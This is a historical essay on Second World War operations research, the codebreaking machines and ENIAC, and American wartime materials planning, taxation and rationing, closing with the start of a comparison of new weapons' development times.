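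The scientists advised, and officers made the decisions and took responsibility for them. The head of a section normally ranked with a wing commander, below the senior staff officers whose work he was analysing, but he could go directly to the commander-in-chief. This arrangement worked best where the scientists shared the daily life of the headquarters. When Fighter Command's section temporarily moved to another site in 1943, the quality of its work soon fell.

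Access was valuable partly because commanders did not always know what to ask. Blackett recalled that the research groups found "the really vital problems" themselves. The convoy study, for example, began as a study of how well escorts and aircraft protected ships, and a group that only answered questions from the staff would probably have missed it. Sections also had to avoid becoming the headquarters' statistics office. Fighter Command's section took on so much routine counting that it lost some of its character as a research group, while Coastal Command's handed such work to a separate bureau.

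Some officers never accepted the arrangement. Donald Bennett, who led Bomber Command's Pathfinder force, complained that scientists started with preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them. Scientists could also be excluded by accident. Coastal Command's scientists had no representative at the meeting where the command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the depth charge, and the official history calls that decision almost certainly a mistake.

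### The dispute over heavy bombers

The scientists had much less success when they challenged the bombing of Germany. In 1941 Churchill's statistical advisers examined photographs from night raids and concluded that only about a quarter of the bombers that claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. The government tried to improve navigation and continued the campaign.

Blackett and Williams wanted more of the heavy bombers for the war against U-boats, particularly over the Bay of Biscay, which boats from the French ports had to cross. Williams's case rested on a simple equation:

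sightings = hours flown × speed × effective search width × surfaced U-boats per square mile

Suppose aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour, and crews can effectively search a strip 5 miles wide. They cover 600,000 square miles, so if there is one surfaced boat for every 20,000 square miles, they should make 30 sightings. If they make only 15, their effective search width has halved, perhaps because the Germans have found a way to detect the aircraft's radar. Because the bay was well defined and the Admiralty had good estimates of the traffic through it, Williams could use the equation to predict what a larger force would achieve.

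Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, resisted a request for 55 bombers because Britain had promised Stalin that it would bomb Germany. John Slessor, who took over Coastal Command early in 1943, also objected to the scientists' recommendation and later wrote that nobody could forecast a battle by "doing sums". Walton believes the analysis overcame this resistance and changed the allocation of aircraft. McCue thinks it failed to overcome the rivalries between and within the services, and that the RAF adopted something close to the right policy only when the United States insisted on how it should use American-built bombers.

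The official record is closer to McCue's view. In March 1943 Slessor agreed to strengthen the patrols over the bay, but not at the expense of the bombing offensive or air cover for convoys. The scientists did not change these priorities, and they could not stop raids on the concrete shelters that protected U-boats in the French ports, although Blackett's figures showed that such raids were almost useless.

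Events partly supported their forecast for the bay. Between May and early August 1943, aircraft sank 28 U-boats there and damaged 22. The campaign was worth fighting, but its success ended when the Germans changed tactics and the boats went back to crossing under water by day. In October, 70 boats crossed and only one was lost.

### How much it contributed to the victory

Germany lost 42 U-boats in May 1943, and Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main convoy routes of the North Atlantic. Fisher, in *Numbers are Essential*, puts the average monthly loss over the previous four months at only fourteen. Lloyd and colleagues attribute the victory to years of gradual improvement in escort numbers, weapons, sensors, training and tactics, and in air cover. Some of the tactics came from a naval unit in Liverpool that used war games to work out how U-boats attacked and to train escort crews.

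The new convoy sizes came too late to explain much of what happened in May. The largest battle of the month was over convoy ONS 5, which had left Liverpool in April with 42 ships, close to the old ideal. Dozens of U-boats gathered against it and sank about a dozen merchant ships. When fog came down, the escorts could still find the U-boats with centimetric radar, which the Germans could not detect. The Germans lost seven U-boats, and Dönitz counted the battle as a defeat. The escorts succeeded mainly because of their radar and experienced crews.

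Codebreaking also mattered a great deal. The wolf packs (groups of U-boats) did best in the winter of 1942–43, when the British could no longer read the U-boats' coded signals and the Germans were reading the convoys' signals. When the British could read the U-boats' signals, they could steer convoys away from danger and send aircraft to those under threat. Aircraft with enough range to reach the middle of the ocean were just as important. Blackett's group knew that about eight hours of air cover a day reduced a convoy's losses by a third.

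Operations research was most important in making air attacks deadlier. Aircraft sank 289 U-boats during the war, about 36 percent of German losses by Walton's figures. If attacks in 1944 had been no more lethal than in 1941, the same number of them would have sunk less than a tenth as many boats. The sixteen scientists were responsible for only part of that improvement. Walton concludes that they contributed significantly but that other factors may have been decisive, and a much stronger claim would be hard to defend. Still, few other wartime projects achieved as much with so few people.

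### After the war

The RAF kept its research sections in peacetime, with smaller staffs. It hoped to exchange scientists regularly with the universities, but this was largely impractical, so for some years the leading practitioners were those who had learned the work during the war. Some took it into civilian life. The British coal and steel industries were early users, and in the United States Philip Morse and George Kimball published a textbook, *Methods of Operations Research*, in 1951. They defined the subject as a way to give "executive departments" a quantitative basis for decisions, a definition that applies to railways and ministries as well as navies.

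The Navy was less good at retaining what it had learned. Waters and a colleague wrote the Admiralty's confidential history of the battle without knowing about Blackett's studies, which were still secret, so they had to work out the advantages of convoy again from the records. While Waters was still at the Admiralty, officials in Whitehall were again arguing about how large a convoy should be.

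## Codebreaking machines and the first electronic computers

The decrypts that helped convoys avoid U-boats came from Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre north-west of London. Its staff used machines to search for the settings of German cipher machines. Bletchley's two most famous machines, the Bombe and Colossus, each went from idea to regular use in about a year. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army ordered for artillery calculations, took two and a half years and was finished too late to be used in the war.

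### The Bombe

German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine with a keyboard, three rotating wheels called rotors, and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. By 1939 army and air force clerks chose their three rotors from a set of five, so they could choose and arrange them in 60 ways. Each arrangement had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, for a total of about 1.05 million rotor settings. The plugboard multiplied this total by about 150 trillion. The Germans changed the settings daily.

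Polish mathematicians were the first to break Enigma. Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors with the help of documents that a German official had sold to France. In 1938 he designed the *bomba*, which linked several replicas of Enigma and ran through the rotor positions. According to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history for the US National Security Agency, the Poles found settings in two hours or less until the Germans enlarged the rotor set from three to five. The *bomba* would then have needed sixty replicas instead of six. In July 1939, five weeks before the German invasion, the Poles showed their work to the British and French.

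The *bomba* depended on how German clerks announced the rotor positions at the start of each message, a procedure the Germans could change at any time. Alan Turing, a mathematician who joined Bletchley Park in September 1939, designed a machine that relied instead on a crib, a guess at some of the German text in the message. At each rotor position, the machine tested an assumption about the plugboard, for example that it joined A to Y. Each pair of guessed and enciphered letters then implied another connection. If these connections led back to A and gave it a different partner, the rotor position was impossible and the machine skipped it. It stopped at the others. Gordon Welchman, another mathematician, added a circuit based on the fact that if A is plugged to E, then E is plugged to A. This reduced the surviving positions from thousands to a few.

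The British Tabulating Machine Company (BTM), which made punched-card equipment, built the Bombes. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley 2020) dates the first prototype to May 1940, and Wilcox dates the first operational machines to August. BTM initially took six weeks to build each one and later finished one a week. It made about 210 during the war, although Turing had reportedly boasted that ten would be enough to keep Enigma broken.

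The demand grew partly because the Germans kept improving Enigma. Early in 1942 the U-boats began using a fourth rotor, and the existing Bombes could not search all the new settings. Cobra, one British attempt at a faster machine, went so badly that in August 1943 Welchman recommended building only 12 of the 34 planned. BTM's rival design worked better, and the American company NCR delivered 121 fast Bombes to the US Navy from mid-1943.

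### Colossus

Germany sent its highest-level army messages by teleprinter, using a cipher attachment made by the Lorenz company. The British called the cipher Tunny. The attachment's twelve wheels generated a stream of letters, which it combined with the message. To read a message, codebreakers needed the pattern of pins on each wheel, which at first stayed the same for weeks, and the wheels' starting positions, which changed with every message. Bill Tutte, a young mathematician at Bletchley Park, had never seen the machine but deduced its structure from intercepted messages.

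In November 1942, after the Germans tightened their procedures, Tutte found a statistical way to recover the starting positions. Five of the wheels had 22 million possible combinations, but he could begin with only two, which had 41 × 31 = 1,271. For each combination, the codebreakers would compare a processed version of the message with the output of the two wheels and count how often the two texts matched. They would match about 50 percent of the time for a wrong combination and about 55 percent for the right one.

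In a message of 10,000 characters, a wrong combination therefore gives about 5,000 agreements, rarely more than 5,150, and the right one gives about 5,500. In a message of 1,000 characters, the right combination gives only about 550, and on average one of the 1,270 wrong ones would score as high by chance. The method therefore needed long messages, and the first two wheels alone required nearly 13 million comparisons for a message of 10,000 characters.

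Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, took charge of mechanizing the method. His first machine reached Bletchley Park in June 1943. Its users called it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions. It compared two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the output of the wheels, at up to 2,000 characters a second. At that speed, the 13 million comparisons would take an hour and three quarters, but the tapes often tore or slipped out of step.

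Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station at Dollis Hill in London, proposed generating the wheel patterns electronically instead. This would take between one and two thousand valves, or vacuum tubes. Most engineers thought so many valves would fail too often. But Flowers had worked in the 1930s on telephone equipment that used three or four thousand valves, and he knew they were reliable if they were left on.

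Historians disagree about how strongly Bletchley Park doubted Flowers. Copeland, relying largely on Flowers's own recollections, describes in *Colossus* a reaction of "incredulity" in February 1943 and says that Flowers went ahead without Bletchley Park's agreement. But in the wartime records that Haigh and Priestley examined, Newman called the proposal "basically the right sort of approach" on 1 March 1943, though he wanted the tape machine first in case the electronic one was late. Haigh and Priestley suspect that Flowers later confused this response with his bitter quarrels over electronics for the Bombes. Newman's notes are better evidence than memories from more than thirty years later, although the surviving Bletchley Park records do not mention Colossus between April and October 1943. The doubts seem to have been about risk and delay, and they did not stop the work.

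Copeland says Colossus took ten months to build. Haigh and Priestley think it became Dollis Hill's main concern only around September 1943, which would leave about four months for detailed design and construction. That was possible because the engineers had already developed the tape reader, logic circuits and counters for Heath Robinson and its successors.

Colossus arrived at Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944 and did its first job on 5 February. Later that month a report described it as "in continual repair", but by March it was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each of the earlier Robinson machines. It read 5,000 characters a second. Later models tested five combinations at once, so 13 million comparisons would take less than nine minutes. Seven machines were running by the end of 1944 and ten by the German surrender, with an eleventh almost ready.

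Other electronic codebreaking projects fared much worse than Colossus, which makes it a poor guide to how quickly a typical wartime computing project succeeded. The US Army's codebreakers spent two years on a machine called Freak and abandoned it because neither its counters nor its memory ever worked reliably. The US Navy's Amber was supposed to test 335,000 characters a second but managed 800, and the first one arrived after the Allied victory. Bell Labs produced a million-dollar machine to break Enigma, but it accomplished little, partly because the British had refused to share their methods during its design.

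Colossus was also a very specialized machine, and nobody could have used it to prepare a payroll, for example. Haigh and Priestley (2018) argue in *Colossus and Programmability* that it was not a computer, because counting was the only mathematical operation it carried out and its users could not fundamentally change its program. Copeland, however, calls it the first large-scale electronic computer.

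### The people around the machines

Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, operated the Bombes. When a machine stopped, a Wren wrote down the rotor positions and restarted it, and another tested the result on a checking machine. They passed promising results to a codebreaker. Changing the drums for the next run took ten minutes, and setting up the connections and starting positions took another 35 to 50.

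Setting up a Bombe often took longer than running it. At the speed Wilcox gives, the machine needed about seven minutes to test all 17,576 rotor positions, and it could test up to three rotor orders at once. Searching all sixty orders on one machine would therefore take twenty runs, or a little over two hours of running time. Changing the drums between runs would take more than three hours, even if the Wrens set up the connections only once.

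Colossus relied just as much on human work. Staff at Knockholt, in Kent, intercepted the messages and checked them for errors. At Bletchley Park a Wren mounted the tape and set the switches, while a male codebreaker interpreted the counts and decided what to try next. Experienced codebreakers wrote decision trees for newer colleagues. Once the codebreakers had the first five wheel positions, they usually passed the message to another section, which worked out the rest by hand. An operator could then decipher it on a separate machine. About fifteen Post Office technicians assembled and maintained the Colossi.

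Newman's section began with one codebreaker, two engineers and 16 Wrens. The work on Enigma eventually employed thousands of people. Machines let codebreakers attack far more messages, and each additional message required people to intercept it, prepare it and interpret the results.

The codebreakers came to depend on machines largely because the Germans made the Tunny cipher harder to break. Until late 1943, the codebreakers could still read some Tunny messages by hand when careless operators used the same settings twice. A new device on the German machines then made this impossible. From August 1944, the Germans also changed the wheel patterns every day, too often for the codebreakers to keep up by hand.

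### ENIAC

The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, produced firing tables, which told gunners how to aim. Women with push-button calculators did much of the arithmetic but, according to the National Museum of the United States Army (NMUSA), struggled to keep up with demand. The Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, or ENIAC, was supposed to clear the backlog. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert designed it at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School. The chronology in *ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer)* dates the contract to 5 June 1943.

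By July 1944 only two of ENIAC's accumulators, the units that stored and added numbers, were working. History of Information says the whole machine was completed in about May 1945, but the chronology shows that engineers finished some units only in September and October, after Japan had surrendered. ENIAC started its first real problem on 10 December 1945. *December 1945*, from the American Physical Society (APS), describes this as a calculation for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, probably about igniting a hydrogen bomb. ENIAC did not reduce the wartime backlog of firing tables.

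The finished machine had about 18,000 valves and weighed 30 tons. It calculated about 10,000 times as fast as a person, so it could do in an hour what would take one person about five years of full-time work. But six women had to work out how to program it by plugging in cables and setting switches, and Copeland reports that preparing and correcting a program could take up to three weeks. Because setup was so slow, the machine was better suited to long, repetitive calculations, such as firing tables, than to many different small jobs.

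| | Bombe | Colossus | ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | May 1940 | By January 1944 | Autumn 1945 |
| First operational use | August 1940 | February 1944 | December 1945 |
| Use at scale | No clear date; about 210 built by 1945 | End of 1944, with seven machines | Never; only one built |
| Start of dependence | By June 1943 for U-boat messages | Between February and August 1944 | Not during the war |

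Some of these dates depend on judgement. Codebreakers already needed the Robinsons for Tunny before the first Colossus arrived, so their dependence on machines began a little earlier.

### Who did the calculating

In the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. These human computers did most of the war's numerical work, using desk calculators and punched-card machines. A few large electromechanical calculators, including the Harvard Mark I, also contributed. Colossus and ENIAC did not, because Colossus did no arithmetic beyond counting and ENIAC began operating too late.

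A punched card stored information as holes, and separate machines sorted the cards, counted them and added up the numbers on them. Large offices already used this equipment for payrolls and accounts. By the end of the war, the US Army's codebreaking service had 1,200 people in its tabulating rooms and close to 400 IBM machines, which processed a million cards a day.

Scientists at Los Alamos initially doubted that punched-card machines would be much use, and raced them against people using hand-operated calculators. The Nuclear Museum reports that the two kept pace for about a day, until the people tired and the machines pulled ahead. Existing machines also had advantages over new designs, because manufacturers could already supply them, clerks knew how to operate them, and staff could switch them to other jobs. Walter Jacobs, an American codebreaker at Bletchley Park, admired the special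 machines there but warned that they took many months to build and left codebreakers with no substitute in the meantime.

### From secret machines to office computers

After the war the British kept two Colossi and dismantled the other eight. They did not release photographs until 1975. Ward (2013), in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*, notes that the first official information amounted to a single page and a few pictures. In 1983 Flowers could publish an account of the hardware, but not of what it was for. The US government released documents about the machines' purpose in 1996, and Britain declassified the main wartime report on Tunny in 2000.

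Copeland thinks breaking up the machines severely harmed science and British industry. Secrecy certainly deprived Flowers of recognition, and it kept other engineers from learning how he had made so many valves work together. But secrecy probably did not delay computing for very long. The Army announced ENIAC to the public in February 1946, and Newman and Turing both took what they had learned at Bletchley Park into computer projects. Newman thought the Colossi would have no further use once the work on Tunny ended, apart from a few specimens for research, and arranged to salvage their counters.

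Offices needed a machine that could switch between tasks without rewiring, which neither Colossus nor the original ENIAC could do. A stored-program computer does this by keeping its instructions in memory. Newman's laboratory in Manchester ran the first program on such a machine in June 1948. ENIAC's users had converted it to a similar style of programming that April, as Haigh, Priestley and Rope describe in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*. A pilot version of Turing's design followed in 1950 and became the basis of a commercial computer, the DEUCE.

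The first commercial deliveries came in 1951, when Manchester University received a Ferranti Mark 1 and the US Census Bureau a UNIVAC. That year the British catering company J. Lyons also began using LEO, a computer it had built itself, for routine office work. IBM sold about 2,000 of its 650 model, introduced in 1954, and more than 10,000 of the 1401, announced in 1959. Computers became common in large offices only in the 1960s, fifteen to twenty years after ENIAC ran its first problem, and most small offices did not get one until the 1980s.

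The Bombe and Colossus each had a few expert users, one urgent problem to solve, and priority for scarce parts. The war sped up the development of the first machines for such narrow tasks far more than it sped up the general use of computers. An office computer also needed dependable memory, programs for many kinds of work, and managers willing to reorganize their paperwork around it. Wartime priority had done little to provide these, and companies spent much of the next two decades working on them.

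## Materials plans, statistics and taxes in the war economy

Office work changed a great deal during the war, though computers came too late to play a part. In 1942 and 1943 the American government introduced new ways of sharing out metals, setting production targets, collecting income tax and rationing consumer goods. Officials relied on printed forms, thousands of clerks, and equipment that large offices already had, such as punched-card machines. These cases are the closest wartime parallel to what AI might change in administration, because they altered who made routine decisions and what information those people used.

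### Priority ratings

In the summer of 1940 the government began giving priority ratings to special military orders. Manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. The ratings were A, B and C, each with ten grades. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, explain how the ratings lost their value. An official who gave every contract the top grade, A-1, could escape blame if one was late. Contractors, who could pass ratings on to their suppliers, also tended to mark everything A-1. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and later added AA and AAA above them.

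A rating set an order's place in the queue, but nothing kept top-rated orders within the supply of metal. If mills could deliver 100 tons and buyers held top ratings for 150, the last to order got nothing, however urgent the need. This did little harm while military orders were small. But in the first half of 1942 the armed forces and other buyers placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year. According to *Defensive War*, part of a 1946 Bureau of the Budget history, a rating became no more than a "hunting license". In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications a week, and over the summer many production lines stopped for lack of materials or parts.

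### The Production Requirements Plan

The War Production Board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, which a few manufacturers had used voluntarily since December 1941. Each manufacturer filed a return listing its products and their ratings, its stocks of scarce materials, its outstanding orders and its monthly needs. The Board added up the returns, compared the totals with the expected supply, and told each plant how much of each material it could buy in the next three months.

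This had an advantage over ratings, because if the Board had to cut a plant's copper, it could also cut the steel that the plant could no longer use. The returns also exposed large surplus stocks. But many manufacturers did not know which metal went into which order, and component makers seldom knew where their products would end up. Critics pointed out that even a company making a vital part for a bombsight could have to close because an office had lost its return.

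The Board made the plan compulsory in June 1942. *Defensive War* says it covered about 30,000 metalworking plants from the third quarter, but *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, says it covered about 10,000 larger contractors from October. The Board's staff had grown from 6,000 to 18,000 in the first half of the year, according to figures Gropman cites, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that the Board still had too few people to run the plan and too little time to organize them. The Army also opposed the plan, perhaps partly because it threatened the military's own system of ratings. The Board announced a replacement five months after making the plan compulsory.

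### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The Board's Planning Committee, a small group of economists and advisers, had already recommended a different method on 3 September 1942. The Board would divide scarce metals among the agencies that ordered weapons, and those agencies would divide their shares among their contractors. Later that month a group of steel experts returned from Britain and recommended the British system, which was similar. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the Army-Navy Munitions Board, joined the War Production Board and combined these and other proposals into the Controlled Materials Plan. Time magazine noted that this took him six weeks. The Board announced the plan on 2 November, put it partly into effect on 1 April 1943 and fully on 1 July. In the meantime the Board ran schools to teach the procedure to officials, officers and businessmen.

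The plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium among "claimant agencies", which included the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission. There were seven of these agencies at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen by August 1943.

For each item it ordered, a claimant needed a bill of materials, a list of the metal used to make one. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) told manufacturers to include the metal that became scrap, which could be most of the total. In one study of 22 types of aircraft engine, 73 percent of the steel was waste. Manufacturers might also have to state the lead time, the number of months between the mill's delivery of the metal and the acceptance of the finished product. Each material had a code number, which made the returns easier to add up.

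Suppose a tank takes 50 tons of steel, including scrap, and the Army wants 2,000 tanks from one quarter's steel. The Board grants 85 percent of the request.

| | Steel (tons) | Tanks |
|---|---|---|
| The Army's request | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| The Board's allotment to the Army | 85,000 | 1,700 |
| The Army's allotment to one contractor | 25,000 | 500 |
| The contractor's own purchases from the mill | 15,000 | |
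| The contractor's allotments to its subcontractors | 10,000 | |

The Army has to give up 300 tanks or take the steel from another of its programmes. The contractor keeps enough of its allotment to buy armour plate and passes the rest to the companies that make its turrets and tracks. Every order to a steel mill carries an allotment number, which works like a ration coupon. The mill reports its shipments to the Board, and anyone who cheats risks a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

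In the fourth quarter of 1943, claimants asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, and the Board allotted about 16.7 million, or roughly 85 percent. The Board expected a supply of 15.4 million tons, and may have allotted more than that to press the mills to keep production as high as they could.

Some products, such as bearings and small engines, went to too many customers for this chain to work. The Board kept a list of about 400 of them and allocated metal directly to their makers. It also had to divide the metals into more than fifty classes by shape and alloy. The work was still much more manageable than under the earlier plan, because claimants and contractors now made most of the detailed decisions.

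The vice chairman in charge of the programme, at first Eberstadt, had the power to divide the metal after hearing from a committee on which every claimant had a seat. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, could overrule him. Military leaders repeatedly proposed taking control of the economy, but Roosevelt and Congress refused. Roosevelt created "czars" of oil and rubber with special powers over their industries, but when the rubber director asked for authority to allot steel and other scarce materials to his new plants, Nelson turned him down.

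It was hard at first to find people with experience of materials control who would move to Washington. Nelson dismissed Eberstadt in February 1943, before the plan started. The plan also did not cover components, so a shipyard might have all its steel and still have to wait for valves or motors. The Board therefore introduced separate schedules for components in February and June. For about two quarters, the office that allocated aluminium shapes to aircraft makers apparently kept a double set of books, overstating its needs to get a larger share.

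### Whether the plan raised output

Eliot Janeway's influential 1951 history credits the plan with flooding the front lines with weapons. He cited munitions production, which roughly doubled from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Many later historians agreed, including Rockoff in 1984.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff revised that verdict using monthly figures. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak. Copper production had peaked in June, and aluminium production peaked in October. In the third quarter, claimants passed on to their contractors only 93 percent of the carbon steel that the Board had allotted to the claimants. If metal had still been desperately short, little of this allotment would have gone unused. The two economists also found that, after allowing for unemployment, the plan had no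 statistically significant effect on output growth. They attribute the surge in output mainly to the time it took to build factories and to the generous profits on war work, and compare it to a gold rush.

The timing is strong evidence against Janeway, although it cannot show what would have happened without the plan. Shortages might have returned and reduced output again. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this unlikely, because by then the factories were running with trained workers and regular suppliers. The armed forces had also reduced their targets several months before the plan began, which eased the pressure on supplies.

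### The feasibility dispute

The reduction followed a dispute over how much the country could produce. In the early 1930s, the economist Simon Kuznets had given the Senate the first official American estimates of national income, the total that people and businesses earn from production in a year. In 1942 he worked under his former student Robert Nathan, who chaired the Planning Committee.

The economists converted the military programmes into dollars, raw materials and workers, and compared them with what the economy could supply. The *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (Civilian Production Administration, 1946) show that at the committee's first meeting, on 20 February 1942, Nathan presented an estimate that national income would be $105–110 billion that year and that $40 billion of this could go to munitions and war construction. For 1943 the figures were $125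 billion and $60 billion. The rest had to cover soldiers' pay and food, civilian consumption, and the economy's other essential needs. Later in 1942 Kuznets put consumer spending at about $75 billion and thought it could fall to $65 billion in 1943, so cutting it further would free only about $10 billion.

The programmes for 1942 already came to $47 billion by the committee's count and about $60 billion by another count within the Board. Nelson chose to aim for the higher figure that the committee gave him. In March the economists warned him again that the goals were impossible, and he asked the armed services to revise them. The services cut some programmes, but in the autumn the total for 1943 was still far too high. The minutes put it at $97 billion, including work left over from 1942, and *Full Tide of War* put it at $115 billion.

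Impossible targets did harm because contractors hired workers and hoarded metal for weapons nobody could finish, while more urgent work waited. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy badly needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, rejected the committee's analysis in September. Kuznets and Nathan wanted a senior body to consider strategy and production together, which would have given civilians a say in what the Army ordered. At a Board meeting on 6 October, Somervell conceded that the 1942 programme would probably finish three months late, but objected that lower targets would force the Army to recalculate its whole programme. Kuznets proposed a ceiling of $75 billion for 1943.

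The committee could only advise. With Roosevelt's backing, Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to revise their programme. On 26 November they reduced it from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion.

| Programme for 1943 | Reduction ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Army supply | 6.9 |
| Aircraft | 3.7 |
| Navy | 3.0 |
| Miscellaneous | −0.8 (an increase) |
| Total | 12.8 |

The largest part of the Army's reduction was $3.9 billion for its ground forces. Kuznets was pleased with the total but noted that the Joint Chiefs had cut least where the targets were hardest to meet. They still wanted 107,000 aircraft, for example, but the industry delivered about 85,000. The economists had also underestimated the maximum the country could produce in 1942, which it exceeded by 10 percent, or about $4 billion. Their error was still much smaller than that of the $60 billion programme,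 which was some $16 billion too high.

Nine months passed between the committee's first meeting and the cut, although the basic calculation was ready at the start. The committee had only three members for most of that time and deliberately kept its staff small, because other offices already collected the data. Soon after this success, in February 1943, a reorganization placed the committee under one of Nelson's deputies, and its members resigned in April.

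### Withholding tax from wages

Most Americans had never paid income tax before the war. Those who did paid it in instalments the year after they earned the money, a poor fit for factory workers with few savings. The Revenue Act of 1942 made millions of these workers taxpayers by lowering the income at which tax began. About 4 million people filed taxable returns for 1939, 28 million for 1942, 40 million for 1943 and 43 million for 1945.

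Beardsley Ruml, the treasurer of Macy's department store and chairman of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed in 1942 that people should pay tax as they earned. In the first year they would owe tax on two years' income, so Ruml wanted to forgive all of one year's tax, which Roosevelt opposed as a gift to the rich. Congress compromised in the Current Tax Payment Act, which cancelled three quarters of the smaller of the two years' bills for most taxpayers. Roosevelt signed it on 9 June 1943, and on 1 July employers began withholding 20 percent of wages above an exempt amount.

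Employers could start within three weeks because they had already been deducting Social Security contributions since 1937 and a special wartime income tax, the Victory Tax, since January 1943. The government also left most of the new work to company payroll offices. The Bureau of Internal Revenue still had to roughly double its staff during the war to handle the returns.

The first problem was the tax return due in March 1944, which combined several taxes with the rules for forgiving the earlier year's tax. Many people found the forms incomprehensible, and Congress simplified the system that spring. Employers had no discretion over the deduction from wages, and only Congress could change the rates. Workers could claim back any excess when they filed a return.

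Wartime wages and lower exemptions had already raised the number of taxpayers sevenfold by 1942, before withholding began. Withholding made it practical to collect tax from so many people on low and middle incomes, and to do so before they spent the money.

### Rationing and price control

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) regulated the prices of most consumer goods and rationed the scarcest. Rationing began with tyres in January 1942, within a month of Pearl Harbor. That May, schoolteachers registered most of the population for sugar rationing in a few days and gave out the first ration books. Nationwide petrol rationing followed in December, and rationing of shoes, meat and processed foods in early 1943.

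Processed foods and meat had a price in points as well as in money. In 1943 each person typically received 48 points a month for processed foods and 64 for meat and fats. If canned peaches ran short, OPA could raise their price in points, so people bought fewer without paying more money. To restock, shops had to hand over the ration stamps they collected from customers, and counting these soon swamped the local ration boards. From early 1943 banks took over much of this work, accepting stamps on deposit and clearing them roughly as they cleared cheques.

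OPA had roughly 60,000 paid employees at its height and well over 100,000 volunteers, who served on about 5,500 local boards. The boards decided, for instance, whether a doctor or a travelling salesman needed extra petrol. The volunteers knew their neighbours and cost the government little, but they could be inconsistent or do favours for friends.

Price control started worse than rationing. In April 1942 OPA ordered most sellers not to charge more than the highest price they had charged in March. Two shops on the same street could have different legal prices for the same can of soup, so customers could not easily tell whether either was overcharging. Congress had also exempted many farm products. After Roosevelt ordered officials to hold prices down in April 1943, OPA increasingly published maximum prices in dollars and cents for each area.

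Consumer prices rose by about 11 percent in 1942 and 6 percent in 1943. Inflation was in the low single digits only in 1944 and 1945, although EBSCO, a reference publisher, says that government measures kept wartime inflation at that level. The 1944 and 1945 figures probably understate inflation, because sellers reduced quality and some trade moved to the black market.

OPA's authority to ration came from the War Production Board, and other agencies decided how much petrol or food was available to ration. Conflicts were common, and at one point OPA and the official in charge of oil issued contradictory press statements about petrol rationing. From October 1942 the new Office of Economic Stabilization could instruct OPA on prices. Congress could also end price control by refusing to renew the law.

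### Which changes lasted

| | Time to full use | After the war |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled Materials Plan | 8 months from announcement | Ended in 1945; revived in 1951 for the Korean War |
| National income analysis of war programmes | 9 months from first meeting to cut | The Commerce Department still publishes national accounts |
| Wage withholding | 3 weeks from the president's signature | Permanent |
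| Consumer rationing | About 15 months to cover the main foods | Ended in stages by 1947 |

The War Production Board closed on 3 November 1945. Most rationing ended that year, although sugar was rationed until 1947. Congress let price controls lapse at the end of June 1946, then restored a weaker version that was mostly gone by the end of the year. Consumer prices rose by about 15 percent in the second half of 1946.

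The plans for allocating metals and food had little use once these were plentiful, and they annoyed businesses and shoppers every day. Tax withholding still raised money in peacetime, and employers already had a procedure for it. The national accounts cost little to produce, and officials needed them to set budgets and try to avoid another depression. Withholding and the accounts were also run by permanent departments, the Treasury and Commerce, while the Board and OPA were emergency agencies.

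The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that emergencies leave government permanently larger, an effect he calls a ratchet. In a crisis the public accepts new powers, and afterwards the government gives up some of them but never returns to where it would otherwise have been. By then officials have learned new methods, the courts have approved them, and people have grown used to them. Income tax withholding is one of his best examples. Milton Friedman, who helped to design it at the Treasury and later became a leading critic of big government, regretted making such growth easier. Federal employment also fits. Gropman cites a rise from 940,000 civilian employees in September 1939 to more than 3.1 million in 1943, and there were still about two million in the late 1940s.

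The main objection is that government would have grown anyway, because richer and older populations want more pensions, schools and health care. Sweden stayed out of both world wars yet built one of the world's largest public sectors. American federal spending fell from more than 40 percent of national output in 1944 to about 11 percent in 1948, only slightly above its 1940 level. Higgs replies that spending is a poor measure, because the lasting change is in what governments have authority to do.

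That makes his claim harder to test, but comparing when countries adopted tax withholding helps somewhat. Neutral Sweden adopted a similar system in 1947, while France, which fought in both wars, waited until 2019. War was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this change. In the United States, the war probably hastened a reform that Social Security had already prepared employers for.

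## New weapons that arrived in time, late or faulty

The Controlled Materials Plan could supply a weapons programme with steel but could not ensure that the weapon worked. The proximity fuze was in combat less than two and a half years after American scientists started work on it. The builders of the atomic bomb had feared a German bomb, but their own was not ready until three months after Germany surrendered. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter first fought two years after its first jet flight, in numbers too small to matter much. American submarines entered the war with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had three main faults that the Navy took 21 months to fix.

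| | Proximity fuze | Atomic bomb | Me 262 | Mark 14 torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | January 1942 | July 1945 | July 1942 | 1926, for its magnetic exploder |
| First operational use | January 1943 | August 1945 | July 1944 | December 1941 |
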